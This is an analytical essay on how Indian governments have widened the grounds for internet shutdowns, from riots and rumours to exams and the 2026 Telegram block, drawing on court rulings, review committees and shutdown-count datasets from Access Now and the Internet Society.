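In Gujarat, a western state with no insurgency, the grounds for shutdowns widened from riots to exams within about six months. On 25 August 2015, a rally in Ahmedabad by the Patidar community, which was demanding reserved places in public jobs and colleges, led to riots across the state. Officials used section 144 to cut mobile internet, and the state's High Court later upheld the order. On 28 February 2016, Gujarat cut mobile internet again, from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m., while candidates sat an exam to become village revenue accountants. Iraq and Syria had begun their exam shutdowns the year before.

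The 2017 rules did not yet exist, so officials probably relied on section 144 for the exam as well. If they did, the use of section 144 had widened from preventing imminent threats to the public peace to protecting a recruitment test, without any amendment to its text.

### Rumours

In May 2017 mobs in the eastern state of Jharkhand killed seven men after messages about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. Similar rumours led to killings in Tripura, in the north-east, in June 2018. One of the dead, Sukanta Chakraborty, had been touring villages with a loudspeaker for the state government to tell people the rumours were false. The government suspended mobile internet and text messages for 48 hours.

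Shutdowns like Tripura's stay fairly close to the conditions in the statute. People had died, more might have died, and the messages were part of the cause. When officials write the grounds in general terms, shutdowns can be used for less serious threats. In September 2017 the state of Bihar issued its own procedure for shutdowns, which lists as a relevant ground "rumourmongering leading to possibility or instances of breach of public peace". Under that wording, a rumour that might lead to a breach of the peace is enough. The procedure does include safeguards. Officials may request a shutdown only if there is no other way to stop the messages, and they must keep it as short as possible and leave government networks running for services such as banking and railways. Bihar's representative told the committee that the state had cut service three times in about two years, each time in one district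 and for at most five days.

The home ministry defended shutdowns to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology by arguing that the internet lets criminals spread rumours and malicious content fast and widely. When members asked how to measure whether a shutdown worked, the ministry's representative pointed to the Delhi riots earlier in 2020 and proposed counting the inflammatory messages that a shutdown would have stopped. The representative conceded that the estimate might be "slightly subjective", but said that in the experience of the police a shutdown "prevents a larger harm". The telecom department's secretary also cited experience of social media making trouble worse.

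A rumour can kill within hours, and police officers who have seen a false video bring a crowd into the street may understand this danger better than a critic in Delhi. However, neither ministry had studied whether shutdowns reduce violence, and the members pointed out to them that India had riots before it had the internet. Counting blocked messages would not show whether shutdowns work, because their purpose is to prevent violence and a crowd can form without messages. A shutdown also stops the police and journalists from correcting the rumour online.

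*Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), a working paper by the political scientist Jan Rydzak, tested how shutdowns affect unrest (a bandh is a general strike). He combined daily records of protests in India in 2016 with records of shutdowns to compare how peaceful and violent protest developed with and without internet access. Violence tended to grow with each day of a blackout, more than it did where people stayed connected. The effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent. Rydzak argues that blackouts push people towards violence because peaceful marches depend on communication and coordination, while riots need much less of either. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, cited his work to the parliamentary committee.

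The study is observational, and officials don't choose shutdown locations at random. If they cut service where they expect the worst violence, violence would rise on those days even if the shutdown had no effect. Comparing protests day by day reduces this problem but can't remove it. The data also cover only one year, before the kidnapping scares, and political protests differ from lynch mobs, which are motivated by the false message itself. Rydzak's result is a good reason to doubt that shutdowns generally calm unrest, but it doesn't settle whether a few hours offline can slow a deadly rumour.

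### How cheating becomes a threat to public safety

Cheating in an exam is not an obvious danger to public safety, so officials who cut the internet to prevent it have to explain how the two are connected. On 26 September 2021, authorities in seven districts of Rajasthan cut mobile internet from six in the morning to six in the evening during an eligibility exam for teachers. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *The internet cannot be suspended in entire districts to prevent cheating* (2021) sets out the reasoning in the orders. Officials argued that candidates might use the internet to cheat, and that people might spread false news of leaked papers or of accidents among candidates travelling between districts. They said this might disrupt law enforcement, public order and public safety.

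Cheating alone does not justify the orders on public safety grounds, so they also rely on the risk of false news, the justification used for shutdowns to control rumours. The Swaddle's *Assam Govt Is Suspending Internet Services to Prevent Cheating in Exams* adds that the Rajasthan orders referred to "anti-social elements" spreading misinformation. Officials could say the same of almost any event that people travel to, such as a cricket final or a pilgrimage. The foundation objected that the orders gave no facts to show how any of these fears might come true. It also argued that the divisional commissioners and the district magistrate had no authority to sign them under the 2017 rules, and pointed out that Rajasthan had already promised its High Court not to cut the internet for exams.

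Assam's government hardly tried to make the connection. Its order of 18 August 2022 cited section 5(2) and the 2017 rules, then suspended mobile internet in 24 of the state's 35 districts to ensure "free, fair and transparent" recruitment exams. The state's board of secondary education had requested the shutdown. Scroll's *In Assam, there is widespread resentment against internet shutdowns for government exams* reports that the order's stated factual basis was that "unscrupulous elements" had earlier used apps such as WhatsApp and YouTube for unfair means. Assam's previous widespread shutdown, in December 2019 during violent protests against a new citizenship law, had drawn little comment, but a resident went to court over the one in 2022.

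About 1.43 million people had applied for nearly 30,000 government jobs in Assam, and in 2020 a police recruitment paper had leaked on WhatsApp twelve minutes before the exam, which forced the state to cancel it. The education board's chairman also said that relatives outside the hall might help candidates. These are good reasons to guard an exam, but none of them is an emergency. The shutdown caused problems for candidates too. One man, whose centre was 85 kilometres from his home, got lost because he could not use an online map. The order covered two periods of two hours, but residents told Scroll that the internet went off well before the first and came back after the second.

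Jharkhand followed in September 2024, when it held an exam for about 640,000 candidates at 823 centres. On 20 September its home department ordered mobile internet off from 8:00 to 13:30 on both exam days. The Jharkhand Story's *Jharkhand HC to examine legality of internet suspension for holding exams* reports that the order cited earlier complaints of leaks through phones and apps. Assam's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, said "They have learnt from us" and was delighted that a state run by his opponents was doing what his own government had done for an exam a week earlier.

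The High Court declined to suspend the order, because fixed lines were still working. The state then cut fixed lines as well for the second day. The home secretary, Vandana Dadel, explained the decision in a note on the government's file, which judges rarely see. The Jharkhand High Court's *Rajendra Krishna versus The State of Jharkhand* (2024) reproduces in full her note justifying the exam shutdown.

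The note begins with an intelligence report of an "attempt towards disruption of exams using the internet". The order two days earlier was about leaks. "Disruption" sounds more like disorder, but the note does not describe who was planning it, where, or how.

An "emergent" (emergency) meeting comes next, with the chief minister and the head of the Special Branch, the police intelligence wing. Its subject was the "smooth conduct of examination", an administrative aim.

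The note then gives three grounds: "larger public interest", "adequate safety of students at large" and "ensuring fair examination". Only the third fits the facts, and the law does not list it. Public interest is not one of the statute's two conditions either. Students' safety comes close to the statutory phrase "public safety", but the note describes no danger to any student.

The note then records the decision to prohibit every type of internet service, including fibre and leased lines, from 8:00 until early afternoon. According to the note, the chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, was out of town, so the file was going directly to the chief minister for confirmation. This implies that such files normally pass through the chief secretary, who under the 2017 rules also chairs the committee that reviews the order afterwards.

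The timing also casts some doubt on the intelligence report. Dadel told the judges that it had arrived at about midnight, but a customer of the operator Jio had received a message at 19:45 the previous evening saying that the state government had directed a complete shutdown. Unless there is an innocent explanation for the message, officials had decided on the wider shutdown hours before they received the report that supposedly justified it. The judges, who ordered fixed lines to be restored that day, could not reconcile the two accounts.

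### Routine policing and administration

In December 2021, three years before the Jharkhand exam, the parliamentary committee concluded that governments were regularly using shutdowns for "routine policing" and even for ordinary administration. Its examples were exam cheating and local crime. It found that these "certainly do not amount to" a public emergency. The committee attributed the problem partly to the missing definitions and recommended that the government add them to the rules.

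The conclusion carries weight because the parliamentary committee that reached it included members of both the governing party and the opposition. But the evidence was weaker than the committee's tone suggests. It wrote that such uses were "reported", and could not check the reports because neither ministry kept records of the shutdowns that states ordered. The committee asked for a central database, but the government refused, replying that states now had to publish their orders (Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, *Action Taken by the Government on the Observations/Recommendations of the Committee*, 2023). The government also rejected a proposal to add retired judges and members of the public to the review committees. When it rewrote the rules in 2024, it left out the definitions too.

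Kerala had the same powers as Rajasthan but told the committee that it had ordered no shutdown under the rules since 2017. Vague wording therefore doesn't widen the grounds by itself.

Human Rights Watch's *No Internet Means No Work, No Pay, No Food* (2023), written with the Internet Freedom Foundation, gives a breakdown by reason. State governments ordered 127 shutdowns from 2020 to 2022:

| Reason | Shutdowns | Share |
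|---|---|---|
| Protests | 54 | 43% |
| Cheating in school or recruitment exams | 37 | 29% |
| Communal violence | 18 | 14% |
| Other law and order concerns | 18 | 14% |

Exams accounted for twice as many shutdowns as communal violence. The exam share would be much smaller if the figures included Jammu and Kashmir, a union territory rather than a state since 2019, where shutdowns were frequent and mostly concerned security. Most of the committee's "routine policing" presumably falls under other law and order concerns, a category too broad to show how serious each occasion was.

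*India Internet Shutdowns Hurt Vulnerable Communities* (2023), Human Rights Watch's summary of the same research, calls shutdowns "a default policing measure". The breakdown supports this for exams, but less clearly for crime. The summary stresses the harm to people in poverty, who depend on the internet to claim food and wages under public welfare schemes. The telecom department had assured parliament that calls and texts stay on during a shutdown, but these are little use to someone who has to go online to claim a food ration.

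### The Telegram block of June 2026

India recorded 65 shutdowns in 2025, its fewest since 2017, but the following June the central government used an exam to justify blocking Telegram nationwide. The National Testing Agency, which runs the entrance exam for India's medical colleges (NEET), had cancelled the 3 May exam after allegations of a leak, and a retest for more than two million candidates was due on 21 June. On 16 June the electronics ministry, on the agency's recommendation, ordered the block until 22 June. It also told Telegram to disable message editing in India until 30 June. Xynou and Filastò (2026), in *India blocked Telegram during exams*, found the app blocked on several networks, and DW, the German broadcaster, reported that it had also disappeared from app stores.

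The ministry used section 69A of the Information Technology Act 2000, which lets the central government block public access to online information for reasons such as national security or public order. This test is easier to satisfy than the one in telecom law, which requires a public emergency or a public safety interest in addition to such a reason, but the measure in this case was also milder.

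The testing agency said it had acted "in the interest of public order" against "cheating rackets", in a statement quoted by The Express Tribune's *India blocks Telegram before retest exam to curb cheating* (2026). It insisted that nobody had leaked the new paper. According to Gulf News' *India temporarily bans Telegram ahead of NEET re-exam to prevent paper leaks* (2026), the agency was worried about channels with names such as "Private Mafia", which were charging candidates for papers the channels did not have. It was also worried that an administrator could edit an old message after the exam to attach the real paper. The message would keep its original time, so it would look like proof of a leak.

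The government thus cited fraud and false rumour as much as cheating. The link to public order is also more plausible than in Rajasthan. The cancelled exam had already fuelled youth protests demanding the education minister's resignation, and convincing evidence of a second leak, even if forged, could have caused serious unrest. Those protests also gave the government a political motive to restrict a messaging app. But it blocked one app for about a week, which would have been a poor way to silence a movement with millions of social media followers.

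The ministry had tried narrower measures first. The Leaflet's *Judgment Summary* (2026) records that the ministry met Telegram on 3 June and notified the company of about 1,300 addresses, of which Telegram disabled 900. The government argued that removing channels was futile because administrators could immediately create copies and move their subscribers to them. Telegram replied that it had cooperated throughout and that blocking the entire platform was an extreme measure that affected more than 150 million users in India, many of them students who used it for study materials.

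Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, said the block punished 150 million users and would not stop cheating, and the Internet Freedom Foundation questioned its legal basis and effectiveness, according to Open Magazine's *‘Punishes 150M Users’* (2026). In The Week's *Why Sarthak Siddhant, Nisarga Adhikary are not impressed* (2026), Adhikary, an ethical hacker, pointed out that people could easily get around the block with proxies. No one can say how much the block contributed to the retest, because the authorities strengthened other protections at the same time and prepared air force helicopters to deliver the papers.

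At the hearing, the judge asked why other users should lose their rights because one group of citizens was sitting an exam, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Delhi HC Dismisses Telegram's Plea Over NEET Retest Ban*. The Delhi High Court still upheld the block on 19 June. Telegram had argued that section 69A covers specific pieces of information, not a whole platform. The government answered that an application's software and databases are themselves "information".

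Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, accepts that the statute's text can support blocking an entire platform, but objects that the judgment contains no limiting principle. Saruparia (2026), in *When 'Information' Swallowed Platform*, worries that the court's reading will outlast the emergency that produced it. If "information" includes an application's code, the Indian government could already use section 69A to block an AI chatbot on grounds of public order.

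## How Indian courts and rules tried to narrow the grounds

The Delhi High Court's Telegram ruling followed more than a decade of litigation over internet shutdowns in India. Judges and rule-makers began adding limits when officials were already using the power, so India is a good test of whether such late limits work.

### Gujarat accepts section 144

In an early case over the Patidar riots of August 2015, Gaurav Vyas, a law student, asked the Gujarat High Court to declare the ban on mobile internet unconstitutional and to stop the state from imposing another. The ban had lasted six days in most of Gujarat and longer in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation. The state replied that it had wanted to stop rumours, Rediff (2015) reported.

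In *Gaurav Sureshbhai Vyas v. State of Gujarat* (2015), Vyas argued that officials should have used section 69A of the Information Technology Act, the provision later applied to Telegram. He said that even if section 144 applied, they should have blocked a few social media sites and left the rest of the mobile internet on. The Gujarat High Court rejected both arguments. The judges thought that section 69A was for blocking particular sites, while section 144 let a magistrate give orders to the companies that provide access. They would normally leave an authority "to find out its own mechanism for controlling the situation", and they noted that broadband and wi-fi had stayed on.

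The judges asked only whether officials had acted arbitrarily or without any relevant material. The state had some, and the judges declined to consider whether it was enough. They also read section 144 as allowing orders when any one of its listed dangers arose, and the list runs from riots down to "annoyance". There were riots across the state, so a stricter test would probably have produced the same result. But officials could also meet this test when the danger was much smaller.

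The Supreme Court dismissed Vyas's appeal on 11 February 2016 without a full hearing. "There can be such ban for law and order," the bench said, according to The Quint's *Banning mobile internet to maintain law and order*. Seventeen days later, Gujarat cut mobile internet for its village revenue accountant exam. Officials may have planned to do so anyway, but neither court had discouraged it.

The same High Court has since become stricter about section 144. According to the legal news site Verdictum, the court in December 2025 quashed back-to-back orders that had restricted gatherings in Ahmedabad since 2016, though the case did not concern the internet.

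### Rajasthan's concession

Dhirendra Singh Rajpurohit runs a hardware store in Jodhpur, and his work suffered when Rajasthan cut the internet for a police recruitment exam in 2018. He petitioned the Rajasthan High Court, arguing that the 2017 rules did not allow shutdowns for exams and that the orders violated freedom of speech. The state resisted at first, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation's *An incremental victory in the Rajasthan HC against internet shutdowns*.

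Then the state's home department gave way. In an additional affidavit, it accepted that suspending the internet for exams did not count as a matter of "public safety" or "public emergency". On 28 November 2018 the judges closed the case in light of that affidavit, as SFLC.in's *Home Department, State of Rajasthan* (2018) records. (SFLC.in is an Indian legal services organisation that tracks shutdowns.)

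This was a concession from a government that had been ordering exam shutdowns, but the judges had not ruled on the question. It is also unclear how much the state promised. SFLC.in reported at the time that the state had made a statement about what the law covers, while the Internet Freedom Foundation later described an undertaking not to impose exam shutdowns again.

Rajasthan did not keep to it on either reading. Four weeks after the teachers' exam of September 2021, the authorities again cut mobile internet in several districts, from 6:00 to 18:00 on two days, this time for an exam for land record keepers. About 1.5 million candidates were taking it across the state, but Jaipur alone had 6.6 million residents (Munjal 2021, *In India, are internet shutdowns in accordance with law?*). In February 2023 the state's recruitment board requested 12-hour shutdowns in seven districts on two days,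 and in Jaipur on a third day (Internet Society, *Internet shutdown in Rajasthan to curb cheating in exams during REET*). Several districts lost service for five hours on 7 January 2024 (Internet Society, *Internet suspended in Rajasthan India 7 January 2024*).

The concession was probably too easy to ignore. The home department had made it, but divisional commissioners signed many of the later orders. Because the case was closed, anyone who wanted to hold the state to the concession had to file a new case, and each shutdown ended within hours or days.

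### Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India

Anuradha Bhasin, the executive editor of the Kashmir Times, went to the Supreme Court on 10 August 2019, six days after the authorities cut off phones and internet in Kashmir. Her newspaper could not publish its Srinagar edition from 6 August to 11 October. The Supreme Court of India (2020) ruled on 10 January, after five months of restrictions.

The judges held that the constitution protects speech and business conducted over the internet, so any shutdown must be proportionate. Officials must have a legitimate goal and enough material to support the order. They must consider alternatives, choose the least restrictive measure, and match its area and duration to the situation.

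The judges also narrowed what could legally count as a public emergency, although they did not define the term. They distinguished everyday emergencies from events that involve, or might involve, serious harm to the public or property. Officials would have to show case by case that an emergency was "of serious nature", which would be difficult for an exam leak.

The judgment also set procedural requirements. Governments had to publish every suspension order, even though the 2017 rules did not mention publication, because people cannot challenge an order they have not seen. Officials could not suspend service indefinitely. If a junior officer signed in place of the home secretary, the order had to state the unavoidable circumstance that made this necessary, and the home secretary had to consider the order independently before confirming it. Orders under section 144 had to state the material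 facts, and the judges held that issuing them repeatedly would be an abuse of power.

The ruling brought little immediate relief to people in Kashmir, because the judges did not restore the internet. They told the authorities to immediately review all their orders, revoke any that broke the new requirements, and consider reopening government websites, hospital services and limited online banking. The government had said it lacked the technology to block only social media. The judges replied that accepting this would give it a "free pass" to impose a complete blackout every time.

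The judges' caution is understandable, because the government said there was still a danger to public safety, and people can die if a court misjudges an insurgency. The judges said they lacked a full picture because they had seen only eight orders and did not know which were still in force. But the government had failed to produce the rest. It also offered to show the judges confidential intelligence without letting the petitioners see all of it. A lawyer for the petitioners said the court could assume such material existed, and the judges did so without examining whether it was adequate. The government's secrecy thus made the shutdown harder to overturn.

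The 15-day cap and the publication duty in the 2024 rules both followed the judgment, but the judgment was harder to enforce. Scroll reports that a foundation asked the Supreme Court to make officials publish their shutdown orders and answer information requests about them. The judges dismissed the application, saying that nobody could reopen a finished case in this way and that other remedies were available, according to DT Next's *SC dismisses plea seeking directions for implementation of internet shutdown guidelines*.

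### Exam shutdowns in court after 2020

On 3 March 2022 the government of West Bengal ordered internet suspensions to prevent "unlawful activities". The dates and times matched those of the state's class 10 exams, and *Internet Shutdowns to Prevent Cheating During Exams is a Disproportionate Measure* (Singh and Mishra, 2022) concludes that the real purpose was to prevent cheating. A Calcutta resident challenged the order five days later, and the Calcutta High Court suspended it while the case continued.

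The West Bengal order, which cited "unlawful activities" rather than cheating, is the best example of a stated ground becoming less candid. Rajasthan had conceded that cheating was not a public emergency, and the Supreme Court had since required that an emergency be serious. An order that named cheating was therefore open to a challenge that the vaguer phrase might avoid. The drafters may not have had either case in mind, but their wording would have hidden the link to exams from anyone who did not check the exam timetable.

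The Jharkhand High Court first let the exam shutdown of September 2024 go ahead because fixed lines were working, much as the Gujarat judges had reasoned in 2015. The Gujarat judges had added that a complete ban "might stand on different footing". When Jharkhand cut fixed lines too, its High Court ordered them restored within the day. No other Indian court order described here changed what officials were doing so quickly. The judges already had a case before them, sat during the shutdown, and obtained the government's file, advantages that most people who lose service for a morning don't have.

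SFLC.in sought a nationwide ruling by petitioning the Supreme Court against exam shutdowns in Arunachal Pradesh, Assam, Gujarat, Rajasthan and West Bengal. At a hearing in September 2022, Justice Bhat asked why it had not gone to the High Courts and said the court could deal with arbitrary shutdowns when they happened, according to Scroll's *Supreme Court seeks Centre’s response on protocol for internet shutdowns during examinations*. The judges asked only the communications ministry to respond, and to say whether it had a standard protocol for such shutdowns and how officials followed it.

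Careers360's *Rajasthan* (2023) reports that on 1 March 2023, days after Rajasthan's shutdown for the teachers' exam, the court refused a lawyer's request to hear a separate challenge urgently. Later that month it accepted that exam shutdowns were a national issue and agreed to hear SFLC.in's case. But SFLC.in's log shows three adjournments between December 2024 and February 2025, one of them at the joint request of both sides. The last entry lists the case for 4 April 2025, more than two and a half years after the first hearings, and records no judgment.

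The Supreme Court has also sent other challenges back to the High Courts. Two residents of Manipur, a north-eastern state, challenged a shutdown there after the government had repeatedly cut service during ethnic violence. The Court declined to hear them because the state's High Court already had a case and had set up an expert committee, according to Digital Watch's *Indian Supreme Court declines plea challenging Manipur’s internet shutdown*. There are good reasons to leave these cases to local judges, who can examine local facts and act faster, as Jharkhand's did. But a High Court ruling against one state government has no effect on officials in other states, who can keep ordering exam shutdowns until someone sues them too.

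### Review committees

Most shutdowns never reach a judge, so the main check on them is supposed to be a committee of senior civil servants. Under the 2017 rules, the cabinet secretary chairs the central government's committee, which also includes the secretaries for legal affairs and telecommunications. A state's committee consists of the chief secretary, the law secretary and one other secretary. That third member cannot be the home secretary, who issues the shutdown orders, but all three members work for the same government as the home secretary.

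The home secretary must send each shutdown order to the review committee by the next working day, and the committee must first meet within five working days. In 2020 the Supreme Court added a further review every seven working days. It also told the committees to check whether a shutdown was still proportionate, as well as whether it met the statutory conditions.

This timetable suits a shutdown that lasts for weeks, such as Kashmir's, but it is nearly useless for exams. A committee that meets five working days after a four-hour shutdown can say that the order was unlawful, but it can't undo the disruption. An adverse finding could still discourage the next order if officials knew about it and expected the committee to reach the same view again.

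The cases described here include no published example of a committee overturning an order. Before 2024, the committees had no express power to set an order aside. Some may have done so privately, or persuaded a home secretary to end a shutdown early, but the public has no way to check. When SFLC.in challenged a series of shutdowns in Delhi in July 2026, it had to ask the High Court to make the government produce the committee's proceedings.

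### Unpublished orders

Governments have also been slow to publish shutdown orders. At the 2022 hearing on exam shutdowns, SFLC.in's lawyer, Vrinda Grover, told the Supreme Court that the states named in the petition did not publish their orders. The organisation made a similar complaint about the central government in July 2026, according to LiveLaw (2026).

These claims come from a party to the cases, and they can't be true of every order. SFLC.in's own petition annexed copies of exam shutdown orders from Ajmer and elsewhere in Rajasthan, including some it listed as publicly available. Compliance seems to have been patchy, but nobody can calculate a rate without the central database that the government refused to create.

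In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Access Now's survey of shutdowns in 2025, Rosson and Anthonio report that governments acknowledged only a third of shutdowns during protests. They make an exception for India, where the law "technically" requires officials to publish shutdown orders. The duty is still valuable when officials follow it. Lawyers could challenge the reasoning in Rajasthan's 2021 orders only because they could read it.

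### Why India's total fell in 2025

The fall to 65 shutdowns in 2025, spread over 12 states and territories, could reflect restraint, a calmer year, or a change of method.

A drop in exam shutdowns probably explains part of the fall. Exam shutdowns made up 29% of those that state governments ordered from 2020 to 2022, yet India is not on Rosson and Anthonio's list of countries with exam shutdowns in 2025. If Indian states really stopped ordering them, that alone would have lowered the total noticeably. There is no sign that they stopped because they held fewer exams. But the survey may have missed some short local shutdowns, and its compilers warn that cases go unreported.

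The courts may have contributed to this. Jharkhand's government lost its case in September 2024, and the stricter rules followed later that year, just before exam shutdowns disappeared from the list. But Rajasthan had ignored its own concession for years, and the Supreme Court's 2020 judgment did not stop exam shutdowns in at least four states. Embarrassment and complaints from voters might explain the change equally well. Evidence that officials had rejected a request for an exam shutdown on legal advice would make the case for the courts' influence much stronger.

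Politics and security probably matter more for the rest of the total. Jammu and Kashmir has had about 449 shutdowns since 2012, more than any other part of India, according to SFLC.in figures cited in Vajiram & Ravi's *Internet Shutdowns in India* (2026), a guide from an exam-coaching company. A quieter year there could lower the national total considerably, even if no official changed their view of the law. The Wire lists religious holidays, protests, conflict and communal violence as the occasions for shutdowns in 2025, which suggests that the more traditional grounds were still in regular use.

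App blocking is a weaker explanation for the 2025 fall. Governments worldwide blocked communication platforms a record 94 times that year, and one national block can replace dozens of district shutdowns while adding only one to the count. But India's Telegram block came later, in June 2026, and no comparable Indian exam block is on record for 2025. The Telegram block may be an early sign that exam restrictions are shifting to app blocks, now that district shutdowns are harder to defend.

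### Changes in conduct and changes in wording

The central government's shutdowns in Delhi in 2026 show which limits officials were following by then. In July the home ministry suspended mobile internet within about 1.5 kilometres of Jantar Mantar, a protest site in the city centre where the Cockroach Janta Party was demonstrating over the leaked medical entrance exam. SFLC.in complained to the Delhi High Court that the ministry had issued six orders in seven days, according to The Pioneer's *Plea against Internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar withdrawn from Delhi HC* (2026). SFLC.in said the orders repeated the statutory phrases "public emergency" and "public safety" without giving supporting facts. The judges never ruled on this. SFLC.in withdrew its petition on 27 July, after the education minister resigned, the protest ended and the ministry restored service.

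The same party called another protest for 10 October, over alleged irregularities in the revision of electoral rolls. At the request of the Delhi police, the government cut mobile internet for 24 hours within four kilometres of Raisina Hill, the seat of the central government. On 9 October, the Supreme Court had told the authorities not to stop all metro and train services. On 11 October, the court issued contempt notices to the home secretary, Govind Mohan, and two other officials for allegedly disobeying it. Thapliyal (2026), in *PIL In Supreme Court Seeks Scrutiny Of Central Delhi Internet Shutdown*, reports a separate petition against the shutdown itself.

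Mohan's affidavit began with an unconditional apology, but the ministry said this was customary in contempt cases, according to Prokerala's *Oct 10 protest curbs* (2026). He denied wilful defiance, according to Business Standard's *Govt apologises to SC over October 10 Delhi curbs, denies wilful defiance* (2026), and defended the shutdown. The government called it a proportionate response to a possible disturbance and cited police experience during the earlier protest on 20 July. It also asked the court to modify its order so that officials could suspend the internet when necessary, provided they followed the law, according to Prokerala's *Govt defends Oct 10 Delhi internet shutdown before SC* (2026). Open Magazine's *Delhi protest* (2026) reports that the next hearing was due on 15 October.

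Both Delhi shutdowns covered a small area, and the October one had a fixed end. In August 2019, the authorities had cut off the whole of Kashmir without telling residents which orders they were acting under. Limits on area and duration therefore seem to have affected how the authorities acted, perhaps because such limits are easy to check. The comparison is imperfect, since Delhi has no insurgency and a wider blackout there would disrupt the government's own work. Gujarat's exam shutdown in 2016 had also lasted just four hours, before any of these limits existed.

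Limits on the grounds for shutdowns have mostly changed how officials justify them in writing. After the Supreme Court ruled that a shutdown requires a serious emergency, Rajasthan's commissioners presented exam cheating as a threat to public safety, and West Bengal's order did not mention exams. The government took a phrase from the proportionality requirement for its affidavit in October 2026. On the question of grounds, judges changed what officials did mainly by intervening during a shutdown, as in Jharkhand, or suspending an order, as in Calcutta.

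The 15-day limit also doesn't stop officials from signing another order when one expires. The Supreme Court called repeated orders an abuse of power in 2020, but it was discussing orders under section 144. SFLC.in's withdrawn petition would have let the Delhi High Court decide whether six telecom suspension orders in a week were also an abuse.

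## What the shutdown counts show about changing grounds

Iraq, Syria, Algeria and India are the first places one would look for widening grounds, so their histories can't show how common it is elsewhere. For that, researchers rely mainly on two datasets, which seem to disagree about exam shutdowns. The Internet Society recorded 59 in 2025, while Access Now recorded 11, out of 313 shutdowns of all kinds. They often use the same traffic data, and most of the gap comes from what each counts as one shutdown.

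### Two ways of counting

The Internet Society has run a public shutdown tracker called Pulse since 2019. Its *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* requires a disruption to be deliberate, to remove internet access and to affect a significant group of people. Staff compare traffic data with news reports, official orders and accounts from partners, then assign each event one main cause, such as an election, exams, protests or war. They include service blocking only if it is nationwide and affects one of the country's ten most popular web services.

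*Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), an audit of these records by the Internet Society and the Venezuelan digital rights group Conexion Segura y Libre, covers 916 events in 61 countries. Exam shutdowns rose from 17 in 2019 to 85 in 2024, then fell to 59 in 2025.

Access Now's data go back to 2016, and its researchers try to count decisions. Access Now defines a shutdown instance as a disruption of more than an hour, or a series of disruptions with similar circumstances, justifications, methods and perpetrators. A government that schedules a whole season of internet cuts for exams in advance therefore gets one entry, while one that makes snap decisions throughout weeks of protest gets many.

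Access Now also uses a broader definition, which includes disruptions that no official ordered from an operator, such as those caused by airstrikes on telecom equipment. It found shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, compared with 18 in an early Internet Society tally for the same year. Rosson and Anthonio attribute 125 of Access Now's 313 shutdowns to conflict, 64 to protests or political instability, 12 to elections and 11 to exams. Six of the election shutdowns also count as protest shutdowns. Some of the 125 conflict shutdowns were acts of war in which nobody used a legal power, so they are weak evidence of how officials interpret a statute.

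### Iraq in 2025

Iraq had six exam periods between May and September 2025, and Access Now counts each as one shutdown. Within those periods the authorities cut service nationwide 36 times and in the Kurdistan Region another 16 times. (Access Now's own count that September had one fewer nationwide cut.)

The Internet Society logs each morning of an exam shutdown separately. It has a page for 1 July 2025, when the Iraqi government ordered a national shutdown from 6:00 to 8:00, and another for 25 August, when the Kurdish authorities scheduled one from 6:30 to 7:45. Iraq therefore had 52 exam shutdowns that year if each morning is counted separately, or six if the mornings are grouped.

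This choice changes the worldwide picture. Access Now also published the number of separate cuts in Syria (11) and Sudan (4), each of which adds only one to its annual total. These figures are enough to recalculate the exam share of all shutdowns in 2025:

| Unit | Exam shutdowns | All shutdowns | Exam share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access Now's published count | 11 | 313 | 3.5% |
| Iraq's cuts counted separately | 57 | 359 | 16% |
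| Cuts in Iraq, Syria and Sudan counted separately | 70 | 372 | 19% |
| The same, with 1,000 separate disruptions assumed for Russia | 70 | 1,355 | 5% |

The last row is included because splitting up only the exam shutdowns would be unfair. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* says that the Russian government appears to have imposed hundreds to thousands of disruptions in 2025, mostly justified as a defence against drones. Its researchers are still verifying them, and for now the dataset contains 17 shutdowns that Russia imposed at home. The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, but any number of that size would bring the exam share back to roughly where it started. Togo, a smaller example, has one entry for the year, although its authorities slowed the internet from 9:00 to midnight every day from 1 July to 5 September.

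Exam shutdowns look even smaller when measured by duration. If each nationwide cut in Iraq lasted two hours and each Kurdish one 75 minutes, the 52 cuts totaled 92 hours, or just under four days. The shutdown in Ethiopia's Tigray region during the civil war lasted about 819 days, and nearly all the longest regional shutdowns in the Internet Society's data accompanied armed conflict or severe instability. A fair comparison would also account for the number of people affected, since most of the Iraqi cuts were nationwide.

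Decisions are a better unit than events for studying the grounds for shutdowns. If an education ministry adds a physics exam to its timetable, Pulse's total rises by one event, even though nobody has used the power for a new purpose. But Access Now does not apply its unit consistently. Its *Shutdown Tracker Optimization Project (STOP)* (2023) says that researchers record repeated cuts in India individually, because each may have its own government order, but treat a run of exam cuts in Iraq or Syria as one. The totals are therefore a poor basis for ranking countries, since Rajasthan could have more entries than Iraq for shutdowns that affected far fewer people.

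The different units don't explain the whole gap between the datasets. The separate cuts that Access Now counted in Iraq, Syria and Sudan add up to 67, more than the 59 exam events in Pulse. The Internet Society may have missed some brief cuts or attributed some to another cause. The four in Sudan are obvious candidates because their purpose was in doubt.

### How much of the rise is real

Pulse's count of exam shutdowns grew fivefold between 2019 and 2024. *Iraq and Syria Account for 85 Percent of Exam-Related Internet Shutdowns* (Kreitem, 2025) gives 75 for 2023, so most of that growth had happened by then. Its figures predate the audit, but its 2024 total of 83 is close to the audited 85. Iraq alone had 55 in 2023 and 46 in 2024, and Iraq and Syria together accounted for 85% of the 2024 total. A change in how often these two governments shut down the internet for exams could therefore produce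 most of what looks like a worldwide trend.

The Internet Society may also have recorded more exam shutdowns because it became better at identifying them. The largest category in Pulse is "government action", which the auditors use when they are confident that a government ordered a shutdown but can't tell why. It contains 389 of the 916 events. Its annual count fell from 119 in 2019 to 22 in 2025, a drop of 97, while exam shutdowns rose by 68 between 2019 and their peak. Better identification could have moved events from one category to the other without any change in what governments did.

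Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* offers three explanations for the fall in "government action": governments' incentives may have changed, they may justify shutdowns differently, or older events may be harder to classify. The last explanation deserves serious consideration because the auditors found that older events were more often unconfirmed and that some of the evidence had disappeared. Oracle's outage monitor has closed, and IODA, a project that detects internet outages, no longer provides data from before 2022.

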